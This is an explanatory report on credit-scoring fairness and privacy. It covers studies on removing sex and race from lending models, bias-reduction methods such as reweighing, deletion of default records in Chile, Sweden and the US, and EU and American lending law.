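| AUC | With sex | Without sex |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.828 | 0.826 |
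| Decision tree | 0.827 | 0.887 |
| Random forest | 0.938 | 0.937 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.888 | 0.826 |
| Support vector machine | 0.811 | 0.806 |
| Neural network | 0.834 | 0.875 |

The large changes probably have little to do with sex. Among the models given sex as an input, the researchers kept only those that used it, and so rejected some that fitted better. They also tested every model on the loans it was trained on, which inflates all the figures. Logistic regression and the random forest, whose results changed by less than 0.002, are the better guide to the effect of removing sex.

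Hurlin and colleagues then tested whether the models approved men and women at different rates. All six did when they used sex as an input. Without it, only the neural network still showed a statistically significant difference. A new decision tree, trained on the same variables with slightly different settings, also showed one. So whether dropping sex makes approval rates more equal can depend on settings that a lender chooses for other reasons. With only 310 women in the data, a model could also show no significant difference by chance.

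To repair the second tree, the researchers looked for a variable whose influence they could remove by giving every applicant the same value. Recording everybody as having no telephone removed the significant difference and lowered AUC only from 0.839 to 0.833. Doing the same with the state of the applicant's current account, which predicts default much better, lowered AUC to 0.742. Deleting a variable and retraining the tree often failed to equalise approvals, because the new tree could use variables correlated with the deleted one.

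On about 26,000 Taiwanese card accounts, Hurlin and colleagues found no significant difference between men and women for most models, even though the larger sample made differences easier to detect. They conclude that sex has no significant link with default in this dataset. Removing it here would not reduce accuracy and would change the results very little.

Navya, Sreekanth and Uma Sankari (2026), in *Structural Gender Bias in Credit Scoring*, drew a gloomier conclusion from the same Taiwanese data. They trained models to predict a customer's sex from the other columns and reached an AUC of up to 0.65. Age and marital status were the strongest predictors, and credit limits and recent bills also helped. They argue that a credit model without the sex column therefore still discriminates through these proxies.

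The result shows that a lender cannot hide sex from a credit model by deleting one column, but it does not show that women's estimated probabilities of default are wrong. A proxy for sex can distort a credit model only if men and women with otherwise similar files differ in risk, and Hurlin and colleagues found little sign of that here. Approval rates for men and women were nearly equal in all 12 models that Navya and colleagues tested.

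### One lender under three legal regimes

Kelley, Ovchinnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Antidiscrimination Laws, Artificial Intelligence, and Gender Bias*, used data from the lender Home Credit to simulate three kinds of rules from different countries. The most permissive let the lender collect applicants' sex and use it in the model. The middle one, which resembles the law in Canada and the EU, let the lender collect sex but not use it to train the model or assess applicants. The strictest, which resembles American law on loans other than mortgages, prohibited both collecting and using it.

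*Anti-discrimination Laws, AI and Gender Bias in Fintech Lending* (Ovchinnikov, 2022) found that banning the use of sex in credit models led to considerably more discrimination against women and slightly lower profits. Machine learning models discriminated less than traditional statistical models under all three rules the paper compared. *How Anti-Discriminatory Measures Can Worsen AI Bias*, an INSEAD Knowledge article by a co-author, explains that the same applicant could get a loan under one country's rules and be refused under another's.

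A lender that is barred from asking for an applicant's sex can still estimate it. Kelley and colleagues found that doing so reduced discrimination further, with a negligible loss of predictive quality. This in effect reintroduces the forbidden variable, so the finding is more useful as evidence of the ban's drawbacks than as advice.

### An audit of 79,251 American loans

Coots and colleagues, whose argument for using protected attributes appears earlier in this report, studied 79,251 three-year personal loans made in 2019 by an American online platform that made all its lending decisions automatically. Unlike most researchers, they had every variable that the lender's model used.

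The researchers compared profits instead of default rates, because default rates can differ between groups even if the lender treats everybody alike. For example, a lender that refuses everyone above a PD of 10% may accept one group with an average PD of 4% and another with an average of 7%, because more people in the second group are close to the cut-off. If the lender prices each loan correctly for its risk, however, all groups should be about equally profitable. They measured profit as an annual rate of return on the money lent, after defaults.

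| Group | Share of loans | Defaulted | Average interest rate | Annual return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 48.0% | 10.7% | 19.4% | 8.3–8.8% |
| Black | 10.4% | 13.4% | 20.2% | 7.7% |
| Hispanic | 18.9% | 12.4% | 20.3% | 8.3–8.8% |
| Asian | 6.1% | 10.6% | 19.1% | 8.3–8.8% |
| Women | 39.6% | 10.5% | 19.6% | 9.1% |
| Men | 43.4% | 11.8% | 19.7% | 8.3% |

Women and men paid almost the same interest, although men defaulted more often. The lender therefore earned 0.8 percentage points a year more on women. On the average woman's loan of about $9,400, repaid on schedule, that comes to about $125 over three years. Black borrowers paid more interest than white borrowers, but not enough to cover their higher default rate.

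Coots and colleagues tested two other explanations for the gaps in profit between groups, and neither accounted for them. The lender deliberately aims for higher returns on riskier loans, but its targets were among the highest for men and Black borrowers, the groups that earned it the least. These borrowers might instead have been better at shopping around and accepted only good offers, but the same gaps remained when the researchers estimated what would have happened if everyone had accepted the first offer.

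The lender withheld its risk scores, so the researchers built their own version of the risk model to test. They trained gradient boosting on the lender's variables without race or sex, and again with both. AUC was 0.665 without race and sex and 0.667 with them, so adding them barely improved how well the model ranked borrowers by risk. The model without them clearly understated Black borrowers' risk and slightly overstated women's, but its default probabilities were about right for white, Asian and Hispanic borrowers and for men. The model with race and sex gave accurate default probabilities for every group.

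The lender's interest rates suggest that its model made the same error. Among people paying the same rate, Black borrowers defaulted more often than white borrowers, and women slightly less often than men.

Coots and colleagues then simulated a switch to the model that used race and sex. They applied it to 125,345 applications from 2021 to 2023, including refused ones.

| Group | Change in approval rate | Change in average interest rate |
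|---|---|---|
| Black | −3 points | +0.8 points |
| White, Hispanic and Asian | about +1 point | almost none |
| Men | −0.5 points | +0.3 points |
| Women | +1.5 points | almost none |

Women would gain mainly by getting more loans. Their average interest rate would hardly fall, even though the existing model overstated their risk. Part of the reason may be that the newly approved women would be riskier than those the lender already accepts, and would pay higher rates. Black applicants would get fewer loans and pay higher rates.

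The audit's profit test covers prices but not approvals, because nobody can observe the returns on loans that the lender refused. Coots and colleagues acknowledge that a lender could refuse Black applicants at random, price the remaining loans correctly and still pass. The simulated approvals also depend on a model trained on accepted borrowers. The loans come from one lender and ran through the pandemic, which may have changed who defaulted. But Coots and colleagues cite other studies in which consumer credit scores understated risk for Black borrowers and, among people with poor credit, overstated it for women, so the pattern is probably not unique to this platform.

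### Inferring race from a surname and an address

American lenders generally may not ask personal loan applicants about their race, so the lender in this audit had to estimate it. It used Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines what a surname and a neighbourhood each suggest. For each racial group, the method multiplies two numbers,

share of people with this surname who belong to the group × share of the group's members who live in this neighbourhood,

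and then scales the results so that they add up to 100%. Suppose half the people with a certain surname are Black and half are white, and a neighbourhood is home to 20 of every 100,000 Black Americans and 5 of every 100,000 white Americans. The products are 10 and 2.5, so a person with that surname in that neighbourhood has an 80% probability of being Black. Estimates of sex came from first names.

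Coots and colleagues counted a borrower with an estimated 80% chance of being Black and 20% chance of being white as 0.8 of a Black borrower and 0.2 of a white one. The results were similar when they gave each borrower only the most likely label. The method produced no estimate of race for 14.6% of borrowers and no estimate of sex for 17.0%.

Uncertain race labels can hide part of a real difference. Suppose 14% of Black borrowers and 10% of white borrowers would default, regardless of where they lived. An auditor has one group of 1,000 people who each have an 80% probability of being Black and another 1,000 who each have a 20% probability, and everyone who isn't Black is white. The first group has a default rate of 13.2% and the second 10.8%. Weighting people by their probabilities gives estimated default rates of 12.7% for Black borrowers and 11.3% for white borrowers, so the 4-point gap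 appears to be only 1.4 points. Coots and colleagues accept that the true disparities may be larger than the ones they report.

If default depended only on the neighbourhood, the weighted rates would be exactly right. But Black borrowers would then default more often because of where they lived, and a model that used the race probabilities would partly be using the address. The simulated model that was given race may therefore have gained some of its information from location. That possibility makes race a less certain cause, but it would not change the finding that the existing model underpriced loans to people whom the method labels as probably Black.

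### Reducing the disparities that remain

Some researchers want to narrow the gaps in approval rates instead of making predicted probabilities of default accurate for each group. *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance* (Alcarva, 2026) compares models using 20,000 applications to a digital lender in southern Europe, where 15.2% of borrowers defaulted within a year. None of the models used sensitive attributes. Logistic regression reached an AUC of 0.734, but it approved people from an ethnically and socially disadvantaged group at 0.67 times the rate of others. A neural network ranked applicants better, with an AUC of 0.792, but it approved the disadvantaged group at 0.58 times the rate of others.

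A more flexible model can combine many permitted variables to guess a person's group more accurately. Hurlin and colleagues describe a study of American mortgages in which machine learning increased the difference between the interest rates of white and Asian borrowers and those of Black and Hispanic borrowers, partly for this reason. A more flexible model may also be better at detecting real differences in risk, which would widen the gap without any proxy.

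Alcarva reduced the gap by reweighing the training data. Suppose 200 of 1,000 past borrowers belong to the disadvantaged group, and 200 of the 1,000 defaulted. If default were unrelated to group membership, 40 of the defaulters would belong to the group. If 60 do, the software gives each of them a weight of 40/60, or 0.67, and each of the group's 140 repayers a weight of 160/140, or 1.14. It adjusts the other borrowers in the same way. The model then learns from weighted data in which the group defaults no more often than anyone else. The lender needs to know which group each past borrower belongs to, but doesn't need this information for new applicants.

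Reweighing raised the ratio of approval rates from 0.67 to 0.85 and lowered AUC by 0.011. American employment regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, so reweighing would bring the model above that threshold. Another method, which trained the credit model against a second network that predicted the applicant's group, raised the ratio to 0.84 with an AUC of 0.765.

The loss of 0.011 is the same as Andreeva and Matuszyk found when they deleted sex and its closest proxies. In the earlier example of 1,000 applicants, a similar loss cost the lender either 5,000 or nothing, depending on where the errors fell. The probabilities in Alcarva's study also look unreliable. Logistic regression had a Brier score of 0.162, worse than the 0.129 a model would have scored by giving every applicant a PD of 15.2%. A lender would therefore have to recalibrate the model before using it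 to set prices.

If the group really does default more often, reweighing also trains the model to understate the group's risk, a problem that AUC does not show. Hurlin and colleagues warn that equal approval rates can mean more defaults in the group that the rule is meant to protect, and that a default may hurt a person more than a refusal. In the American audit, making the PDs accurate would mean refusing more Black borrowers, whereas making approvals more equal would mean accepting more.

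Hurlin and colleagues describe another remedy, which Pope and Sydnor proposed in 2011. The lender trains the model with sex included, then ignores the weight on sex when it scores applicants. In the car loan data, a job done mostly by women would keep its multiplier of 0.60 instead of falling to 0.54 by standing in for sex. This stops proxies from standing in for sex, but it would make women's PDs less accurate, because the proxies had been partly correcting them.

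### When the sensitive attribute itself carries noise

A lender could also protect people by randomising the attribute. In randomised response, each person reports their true sex with a fixed probability and otherwise reports the other one. That probability equals the earlier limit on an attacker's correct guesses, 73% at an ε of 1, so nobody can be sure of any one person's sex from their report.

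If 1,000 men default at 12% and 1,000 women at 8%, the people recorded as women will include some men and default at 9.1%, and the people recorded as men will include some women and default at 10.9%. A model trained on these records finds a gap of 1.8 points instead of 4. At an ε of zero, every report is random, and the model learns nothing about how default rates differ by sex. The noise therefore puts the model between one that uses sex fully and one that does not use it.

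Ghoukasian and Asoodeh (2025), in *Optimal Fairness under Local Differential Privacy*, review experiments in which noise of this kind made decisions more equal across groups with little loss of accuracy. Noise in training often has the opposite effect, as in the example of the rare handwritten digits. Ghoukasian and Asoodeh also worked out which pattern of random answers shrinks the gap between groups most. They proved that, for models with the best available balance of accuracy and equality, a smaller gap in the training data means a smaller gap in decisions. These results are not specific to credit, and the smaller gap is an improvement only if fairness means similar approval rates. By the standard of Coots and colleagues, the noise would bring back part of the pricing error.

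Noisy answers may be more useful for auditing. With equal numbers of men and women, the measured gap is 0.46 times the true one at an ε of 1, so an auditor can divide a measured gap of 1.8 points by 0.46 and recover about 4 points without knowing any borrower's sex for certain. The auditor needs nearly five times as many borrowers to be as precise as with true answers.

Lenders can combine noise with equal approval rates more directly. *Fairness Meets Privacy* (Say, Denis and Pinot, 2025) describes a method that first trains a model with differential privacy and then adjusts each group's scores, again with noise, until the groups' approval rates are close. The second step requires people's details and groups but not whether they repaid, so a lender could include applicants it had refused. As the number of people grows, the method approaches equal rates almost as fast as the best methods without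 privacy. But it adjusts each new applicant's score according to their group, and most lenders' lawyers would reject that as explicit differential treatment.

### Whether the model should use sex and race

The case for using sex and race in credit models is strongest for women. Models that used sex approved more women in the car loans, the simulation of three legal regimes and the American audit. In the audit, they also estimated default probabilities more accurately for both sexes. For this reason, Ovchinnikov recommends that countries allow the responsible collection and use of data on sex.

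Andrew Selbst, a law professor at UCLA, said in MIT Technology Review's *There's an easy way to make lending fairer for women* (2019) that such a change would let bad actors add race and sex to their models, "discriminating wildly in a way that's very hard to police". He also worried about unintended harm to transgender and nonbinary people, whom a model with only two sexes would misdescribe.

The test that Coots and colleagues used addresses part of his objection. If a lender charged Black borrowers more than their risk justified, its loans to them would earn unusually high returns, which the test would detect using only repayment records and an estimate of each borrower's group. But the test could not detect a lender that used race to turn people away. A ban on using race is easier to enforce in that case, because an examiner can check the list of variables. That advantage shrinks if the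 lender can use proxies for race instead.

The simulated results for Black applicants are a harder problem for supporters of the change. About 30 of every 1,000 would lose a loan they could now get, and those who still got one would pay more on average. Some of these applicants would have repaid, but would be refused a loan or charged more because others of their race defaulted. Supporters can reply that cheap credit does not help someone who is likely to default. That is true of the borrowers who default, but the great majority of Black borrowers in the audit did not.

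A country that allowed lenders to use sex but not race could not defend the distinction on accuracy grounds, because the audit found a larger error for Black borrowers than for women. It would have to argue that some groups should not be charged for their average risk, which is also the argument for protecting cancer patients.

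## Letting borrowers withhold relevant information

Most rich countries already require credit bureaus to delete a borrower's missed payments after some years, even though missed payments predict default very well. *Should Defaults Be Forgotten?* (Bos and Nakamura, 2014) lists limits of seven years in the United States and three in Sweden, while Finland and Norway delete the record as soon as the borrower repays. Dropping a column from a dataset changes only a model's predictions, but deleting records in a real market also changes what lenders charge, who applies and perhaps how carefully people repay.

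### Pricing good and bad risks alike

Suppose 1,000 borrowers have never defaulted and have a 4% chance of defaulting on a new loan. Another 1,000 have an old default on file and a 12% chance. Each default costs the lender 3,000, so a lender that can see the old defaults must charge each borrower in the first group 120 and each in the second 360 to cover its losses. If the bureau deletes the old defaults, all 2,000 files look the same. The average risk is 8%, so the lender charges everyone 240, which economists call pooling. The safer borrowers pay 120 more, the riskier ones pay 120 less, and the AUC of a model that relied only on the old defaults falls from 0.64 to 0.5.

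People also react to the charge. Suppose every 10 added to it puts off 10 people in each group, and every 10 taken off attracts 10 more. At 240, only 880 safer people borrow but 1,120 riskier ones do, and the lender loses 28,800. To break even, it has to raise the charge to about 255, which leaves 865 safer borrowers and 1,105 riskier ones. This shift towards riskier borrowers is known as adverse selection.

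The riskier group is then about 111,000 better off and the safer group about 126,000 worse off. The difference of 15,000 is waste, because some safe people go without loans that were worth more to them than they cost to provide, and some risky people take loans that are worth less to them than they cost. If the two groups' risks were 6% and 10%, the riskier group would gain about 58,000 and the waste would be 3,600. Halving the difference in risk roughly halves the gain but cuts the waste to about a quarter, so hiding small differences in risk wastes much less than hiding large ones.

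Hiding illness let ill applicants borrow in the earlier example, but pooling applicants can also stop people from borrowing. If a lender with a 10% risk cut-off couldn't see old defaults, and more than three-quarters of its applicants had one, the average risk across all applicants would exceed the cut-off. The lender would then refuse everybody, including people with a 4% risk.

### Chile's mass deletion

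In 2012 Chile made its credit bureaus stop reporting the defaults of 2.8 million people, 21% of the adult population. Liberman, Neilson, Opazo and Zimmerman studied the results in *The Equilibrium Effects of Information Deletion* (2018), using data on every bank borrower in Chile and the deleted records. They trained machine learning models to predict default with and without the deleted records, and so measured how much each person's apparent risk had changed. They then compared changes in borrowing between people whose apparent risk rose and people whose apparent risk fell.

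People who now looked riskier borrowed 6.4% less, and people who now looked safer borrowed 11.8% more. Total borrowing fell by 3.5%. The researchers estimated that the deletion left borrowers and lenders as a whole worse off under several assumptions about how lenders set prices.

Chile's deletion of credit information raised apparent risk most for poorer people who had not defaulted and had short borrowing histories, and lowered it most for poorer people who had defaulted. Much of its effect was therefore to move credit from some poor Chileans to others. Zimmerman said in Chicago Booth's *Why Wiping People's Credit History Hurts the Most Vulnerable* that "policies that restrict information hurt the kinds of people you intend to help", which describes only the effect on the first group.

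A smaller American purge followed a similar pattern. In 2017 the credit bureaus removed public records other than bankruptcies from people's credit reports. According to *The Equilibrium Effect of Information in Consumer Credit Markets*, people who lost such a record were 1.2 percentage points more likely to have a credit card a year later and 0.5 percentage points more likely to have a car loan. Their card limits and card debt both rose by 6%. Among people who had never had a public record, credit moved away from the parts of the market where such records had been common.

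Deleting records pools the people who had them with those who never did, so a clean file indicates the average risk across both groups. Suppose the default risk is 12% for people who had a record and 4% for everyone else. In a market where 30% of people have just had a record deleted, a clean file indicates a 6.4% risk. In a market where only 5% had a record, it indicates 4.4%. Someone who has always paid on time therefore loses more from deletion in a market where more people had records.

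### Old bankruptcies and car loans

American credit bureaus must remove a bankruptcy after seven or ten years, depending on its type. Jansen, Nagel and colleagues (2022), in *Data and Welfare in Credit Markets*, found in TransUnion records that when a bankruptcy was removed, credit scores rose by 17 points, the interest rate on new car loans fell by 0.226 percentage points, and people borrowed $18 more. On a $20,000 car loan, the lower rate saves about $45 in the first year.

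The researchers estimated the gains and losses from these changes using the same reasoning as in the example above. They assumed that competition among lenders made the interest rate before the flags were removed reflect the true cost of lending to these people. They used the change in borrowing to estimate how strongly demand responds to price, then combined this with the cost of lending to calculate the transfer and the waste. Removing the flags transfers about $19 million a year to people who were once bankrupt and wastes about $598,000, or three cents for every dollar transferred.

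Chicago Booth's *Financial Data Privacy Could Help Fight Poverty* reports the researchers' argument that withholding data from banks could help the poor more efficiently than a minimum wage or rent control. The evidence is too narrow to support that claim. Withholding the data causes little waste because it changes prices little, partly because a seven-year-old bankruptcy is less informative to a lender than a recent one. The researchers found little evidence of adverse selection, but they looked at car loans, where the lender can take back the car. When Chile deleted the default records of a fifth of its adults at once, total borrowing fell. The two studies are compatible, and the age and number of the deleted records probably account for much of the difference.

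### Six months less in Sweden

Until October 2003, Sweden's main credit bureau deleted records of missed payments at the end of the calendar year in which they turned three years old, so they stayed on file for about 42 months on average. After that, it deleted each record after exactly 36 months. The government made the change because better computers made it possible, so it is a fairly clean natural experiment.

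Bos and Nakamura followed 15,683 people drawn at random from the bureau's register and 132,358 people who had used pawnbrokers. When a person's last missed payment was deleted, their estimated probability of default fell by 14 percentage points on average, and the number of loans and total credit available to them later grew by more than half.

Lenders became more cautious when the government announced the change. Applicants were about as risky as before, but those who got credit were safer on average. Borrowers' behaviour seems to have changed too. In the pawnbroker sample, people whose records had disappeared after three years were more likely to miss another payment one to two years later than people whose records had lasted about five months longer.

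Across the whole population, however, the share of people with a missed payment on file fell to a new low, new missed payments became slightly less common and unsecured lending grew. Bos and Nakamura conclude only that they cannot rule out that the shorter period was better. The national figures are weaker evidence than the comparison between people who waited for different lengths of time, which counts against early deletion. Unsecured lending was already growing before 2003, and many other things could have changed the national figures.

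### Medical bills on American credit reports

All these deletions removed facts that help to predict default. The dispute over medical debt in the United States is partly about whether such debt helps to predict default. In *Digital Library* (2026), Chi Chi Wu of the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, says about 15 million people have medical debt on their credit reports. Wu argues that many studies have found that it does little or nothing to predict whether somebody will repay a loan, and that people often do not owe the bill because of confusion with insurers.

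A CFPB study that Wu links to reached a narrower conclusion, that medical debt lowers people's credit scores too much. That could be true even if medical debt predicts default a little. Suppose one borrower in ten has an unpaid medical bill and a 9% risk of default, while the other nine have an 8% risk. Deleting the bills would cost each of the other nine about 3 and save the tenth 27. If the bills don't help predict default, deleting them costs nobody anything and makes scores more accurate. Either way the cost is small. ConsumerAffairs' *Court strikes down Biden-era rule banning medical debt from credit reports* reports that Mike Rounds, a Republican senator, warned that deletion would give banks a "less clear credit picture" and limit access to credit. This would be a serious problem only if medical debt predicted default much better than these studies suggest.

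In January 2025 the CFPB issued a rule that would have banned medical debt from credit reports. The government estimated that the rule would remove almost $50 billion of debt, according to Mondaq's *Federal Judge Vacates CFPB Medical Debt Rule*. A credit union group and the credit bureaus' trade association sued. After the change of administration the CFPB took their side, which left two people with medical debt and two clinics to defend the rule. A federal court in Texas struck the rule down in *Cornerstone Credit Union League v. Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2025). The Fair Credit Reporting Act lets bureaus report medical debt, and lenders use it, if it is coded to protect the patient's privacy. The court held that the CFPB could not forbid what the statute allows, so the outcome did not depend on how well medical debt predicts default.

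As of late 2026, no federal ban on reporting medical debt is in force. The three national credit bureaus voluntarily leave out some medical debt, and a number of states have banned or restricted reporting of the rest. In September 2026, Wu called it a critical question whether federal law overrides these state laws. An anonymous newsletter, *URGENT FOLLOW-UP* (2026), reports that the CFPB has reversed its earlier position and now holds that it does, and that industry groups have challenged laws in Colorado and Texas in court. If the industry wins, the bureaus will be free to report the debts that these states wanted to keep off credit reports.

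### Records that borrowers can choose to share

Some lenders face the opposite problem, because they have never had any facts about the applicant. Many people in poorer countries have no credit file, but most have a phone. Björkegren and Grissen (2019), in *Behavior Revealed in Mobile Phone Usage Predicts Credit Repayment*, studied 7,068 customers of a South American phone company who moved from prepaid to monthly billing, which gave each about $30 of credit a month. The company cut off anyone more than 15 days late, and 11% of customers defaulted this way.

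The researchers used records of calls and text messages from before the switch. The records included times, lengths and locations but not content. From these they calculated about 5,500 indicators that might plausibly relate to repayment. For example, spending that follows a monthly cycle may mean a customer has a regular salary, and calls that others return may be a sign of stronger social ties.

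| | Customers with a credit file | Customers without one |
|---|---|---|
| AUC, phone records | 0.61–0.76 | 0.63–0.77 |
| AUC, credit bureau data | 0.51–0.57 | No score possible |
| Default rate if the company accepts the safer half by bureau data | 9.7% | – |
| Default rate if it accepts the safer half by phone records | 8.3% | 6.6% |

The 6.6% applies to people without a file who would have fallen in the safer half of those with one. For them, phone records allow a rough prediction where there would otherwise be none. The comparison with bureau data is less impressive than it looks, because only 59% of the customers had even one company currently reporting an account to the bureau. The phone company had accepted customers with all kinds of credit history, so the researchers could observe repayment by people a normal lender would have refused. But a $30 phone bill differs from a bank loan,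 and a customer who wants to keep a phone number has a special reason to pay. Patterns in phone use can also change. The researchers had to compare customers only with others who joined in the same period, since otherwise the model's estimates of individual risk were mixed with the effects of events that affected everybody at the time.

Bank records are closer to what a lender wants to know. Under open banking, customers can have their bank share their transactions with another company, which can then see their wages, rent and overdrafts. *The Use of Cash-Flow Data in Underwriting Credit* (2019), by the American research organisation FinRegLab, tested such data from six companies that already used them. It found that the data predicted repayment about as well as traditional credit scores and could often separate better from worse risks among people with the same score. This supports regulators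 who want lenders to use bank records for people with little credit history, although the companies could observe repayment only among applicants they had accepted.

These records reveal far more than a borrower's ability to repay. Blumenstock and Kohli point out that a phone's location history can show visits to a place of worship or a drug rehabilitation clinic. A borrower who shares records to get a loan cannot easily share only the parts that concern repayment.

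### Why silence counts against an applicant

Sharing is voluntary under open banking, but an applicant's refusal can affect the lender's decision. Suppose equal numbers of applicants have default risks of 4%, 6%, 8%, 10% and 12%, and each can prove their risk by sharing bank records. At first the lender assumes that anyone who does not share has the average risk of 8%. Applicants at 4% and 6% gain by sharing, so they do. The average among the rest is now 10%, so applicants at 8% share as well. That raises the average to 11%, and applicants at 10% share too. Only those at 12% remain, so the lender treats anyone who does not share as a 12% risk.

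Ben may have a 4% risk of default and not want a bank to read his transactions. If each default costs the lender 3,000, his privacy costs him 240, because he pays 360 instead of 120. The lender can charge him more because people who refuse default more often, even if it doesn't disapprove of secrecy or ask why he refused.

The process stops earlier if some people stay silent for reasons unrelated to risk. If a fifth of the applicants at every risk level never share, whatever it costs them, the silent group settles at an average risk of about 9.8%. Applicants at 10% then prefer to stay silent, and Ben pays about 295. Privacy therefore costs a borrower less when many people want it, and more as sharing becomes normal. *Open Banking* (He, Huang and Zhou, 2023), a theoretical paper, shows that data sharing can leave all borrowers worse off if it gives new lenders too great an advantage over banks.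 This can happen even though sharing is voluntary, because lenders draw conclusions from each borrower's decision.

Withholding a fact may not keep it hidden, since a lender can often estimate a missing income from an applicant's other details, as the tests of PCAL showed. Letting each borrower decide therefore protects much less than deleting a fact for everyone. When a Swedish bureau deletes a missed payment, a clean file no longer shows whether its owner has always paid on time, so no borrower draws attention by withholding that fact. The protection weakens if lenders ask for bank statements instead, because an old statement may show payments to a debt collector. A legal ban on using the data also prevents this, if lenders obey it.

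### What a second chance is worth

The case for deletion rests partly on the effects of a bad record outside the credit market. In *The Labor Market Effects of Credit Market Information*, Bos, Breza and Liberman (2016) used the same Swedish change to study the employment of people who had borrowed from pawnbrokers. A default in February 2000 stayed on a borrower's record for 44 months, while one in February 2001 stayed for 36. Defaults in late autumn stayed for 36 months in either year, so the researchers could use those borrowers to allow for general changes in the economy.

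An extra year with a bad record cost people about $1,000 in wages, four times the reduction in their credit. The 2018 version adds that it lowered employment by three percentage points. Employers seem to have caused most of the loss by checking records when they hired. Lenders could see how many payments a person had missed, but employers saw only whether there were any. When the bureau deleted the records of people with few missed payments, their chances of having a job rose as much as anyone's, because employers had pooled them with people who had missed many. Their credit did not increase, presumably because lenders already knew they were fairly safe.

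In the United States, by contrast, *Bad Credit, No Problem?* finds that removing bankruptcy flags greatly increased people's credit limits but had no effect on their employment or earnings. Both results may be right, because the American records were much older and the people in the Swedish study were on the margins of the job market. The American study also finds that a bankruptcy still predicted trouble with credit after the flag was removed, but was not a useful predictor of how people did at work. Hiding credit records from employers but not from lenders would therefore not make lenders' predictions less accurate, and in a country like Sweden it might deliver much of the benefit of removing the records altogether.

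Some defaults may also be poor predictors of how somebody will handle a loan. A Swedish record could come from an unpaid parking ticket or a forgotten bill of about $13. In a theory by Elul and Gottardi, which Bos and Nakamura use, deleting records also affects behaviour. People are less careful before they default because they expect a shorter punishment. After deletion, they again have a clean record and access to cheaper loans to lose, so they may try harder to repay.

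Whether people do try harder is uncertain. In Sweden, credit scores stayed better for more than two years after deletion, which fits the theory. Musto found that Americans' scores rose at first after a bankruptcy disappeared from their files, but within about three years were worse than they would have been otherwise. A bankruptcy is usually a more deliberate step than a missed bill, and lenders have more reason to remember it.

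Hiding an old or minor default therefore seems worth some loss of accuracy, because it changes loan prices little and may spare somebody a long spell out of work. The argument is much weaker for recent, serious defaults. Hiding those harms, among others, poor borrowers with short but clean histories, who cannot then show that they are safer than their neighbours. Jansen and colleagues note that, in principle, a government could do better by letting lenders see everything and compensating the riskier borrowers in cash, but that governments often cannot arrange such payments.

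## What the law requires lenders to hide, use and explain

Governments rarely compensate riskier borrowers in cash, so many instead regulate what lenders may know. Legislators also expect lenders to judge applicants accurately and explain refusals, and these demands can conflict. A bank that never records race cannot easily check whether its model misjudges Black applicants, and scrambling data may leave a bank unable to tell an applicant why it refused a loan.

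### When data stop being personal

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers information about any identified or identifiable person. It does not cover anonymous data, so a lender may train on them, share them and keep them indefinitely. To decide whether people are identifiable, the lender has to consider every method that it or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to identify them, given the cost, the time and the available technology.

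In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held in *EDPS v SRB* that pseudonymised data can be anonymous to a recipient who has no reasonable way of identifying anyone. The Single Resolution Board, an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from former shareholders and creditors of a Spanish bank. It sent some of them to the consultancy Deloitte with codes in place of names, and only the Board could match the codes to people. The court held that the Board still had to tell the commenters, when it collected their comments, who might receive them, whether or not Deloitte could identify anyone.

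The file that lists Anna's loan under code 7402 is personal data for the lender, which holds the key to the codes, and for a credit bureau that has named records of the same loans. For a university researcher with no such records, it might be anonymous. Even if it is, the lender should have told Anna that it might pass her data on. The neighbour who recognised Anna's row shows how easily a lender could misjudge what a recipient knows.

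British practice is similar. The ICO looks at whether a recipient could single a person out, link records about them or infer something new, and it considers limits on access as well as changes to the data. BankCo's lightly blurred records could therefore qualify as anonymous as long as only approved institutions can see them, even though each of the five printed records is still closest to its owner. The same file would probably not qualify if BankCo published it. The ICO also expects BankCo to repeat the assessment periodically, because a file can become easier to match as other data appear.

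Trained models can contain personal data too. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, advised that a model counts as anonymous only if the chance of extracting personal data from it, directly or through queries, is insignificant. A logistic regression trained with a small ε should meet this standard fairly easily. A tabular foundation model that keeps the lender's past loans available while it scores applicants would have much more trouble meeting it.

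### Facts that lenders may not use

The GDPR's data minimisation rule requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purpose. It sets no threshold for how much a variable must improve a prediction. In the car loans that Andreeva and Matuszyk studied, including the applicant's sex barely improved the ranking. This suggests that the bank did not need it, although using it would have helped many unmarried women get a loan.

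The EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026, covers most consumer loans up to €100,000 but not mortgages. Lenders must assess applicants using relevant and accurate information about their finances, in proportion to the size and risk of the loan. They may not use the GDPR's special categories of data, which include ethnic origin, religion and health, or information from social networks. The directive does not mention search queries and browsing records, which the European Data Protection Supervisor had also wanted to ban, so a lender that wanted to use them would have to argue that they are necessary financial information.

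The rules are harder to apply to bank statements, which mix permitted and forbidden facts. In 2022 the Court of Justice held that information that indirectly reveals a sensitive fact gets the same protection as the fact itself. The ban therefore probably covers a payment to an oncology clinic, even though the transaction record is financial. A lender can sort payees into broad categories and delete the medical ones before the data reaches its model. This keeps betting companies visible, whereas replacing every payee with the same placeholder would hide them.

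In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit bureau, could not keep a record of a person's discharge from insolvency for longer than the public register did. The register deletes the record after six months, but SCHUFA had been keeping it for three years.

American rules restrict what information lenders may collect as well as how they may use it. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) forbids lenders to discriminate by race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status or age, or because an applicant's income comes from public assistance. Regulation B, which implements the Act, generally forbids them even to ask about race, religion, national origin or sex. The main exception is for mortgage lenders, who must ask about race and sex so that regulators can look for discrimination. A statistically sound scoring system may,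 however, use age, provided that age does not count against applicants aged 62 or over.

The GDPR does not treat sex as a special category of data, so an EU lender may record an applicant's sex for testing under the regulation's ordinary rules. Equal treatment law still forbids sex discrimination in access to services. Ethnic origin is much harder to record, which matters more once lenders have to test their models.

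### Accuracy and bias testing under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act classes software that assesses people's creditworthiness as high-risk. It requires training and test data to be relevant, representative enough and, as far as possible, free of errors. The company that develops the system, called the provider, must reach an appropriate level of accuracy and declare it. The provider must also examine its data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, and act on what it finds.

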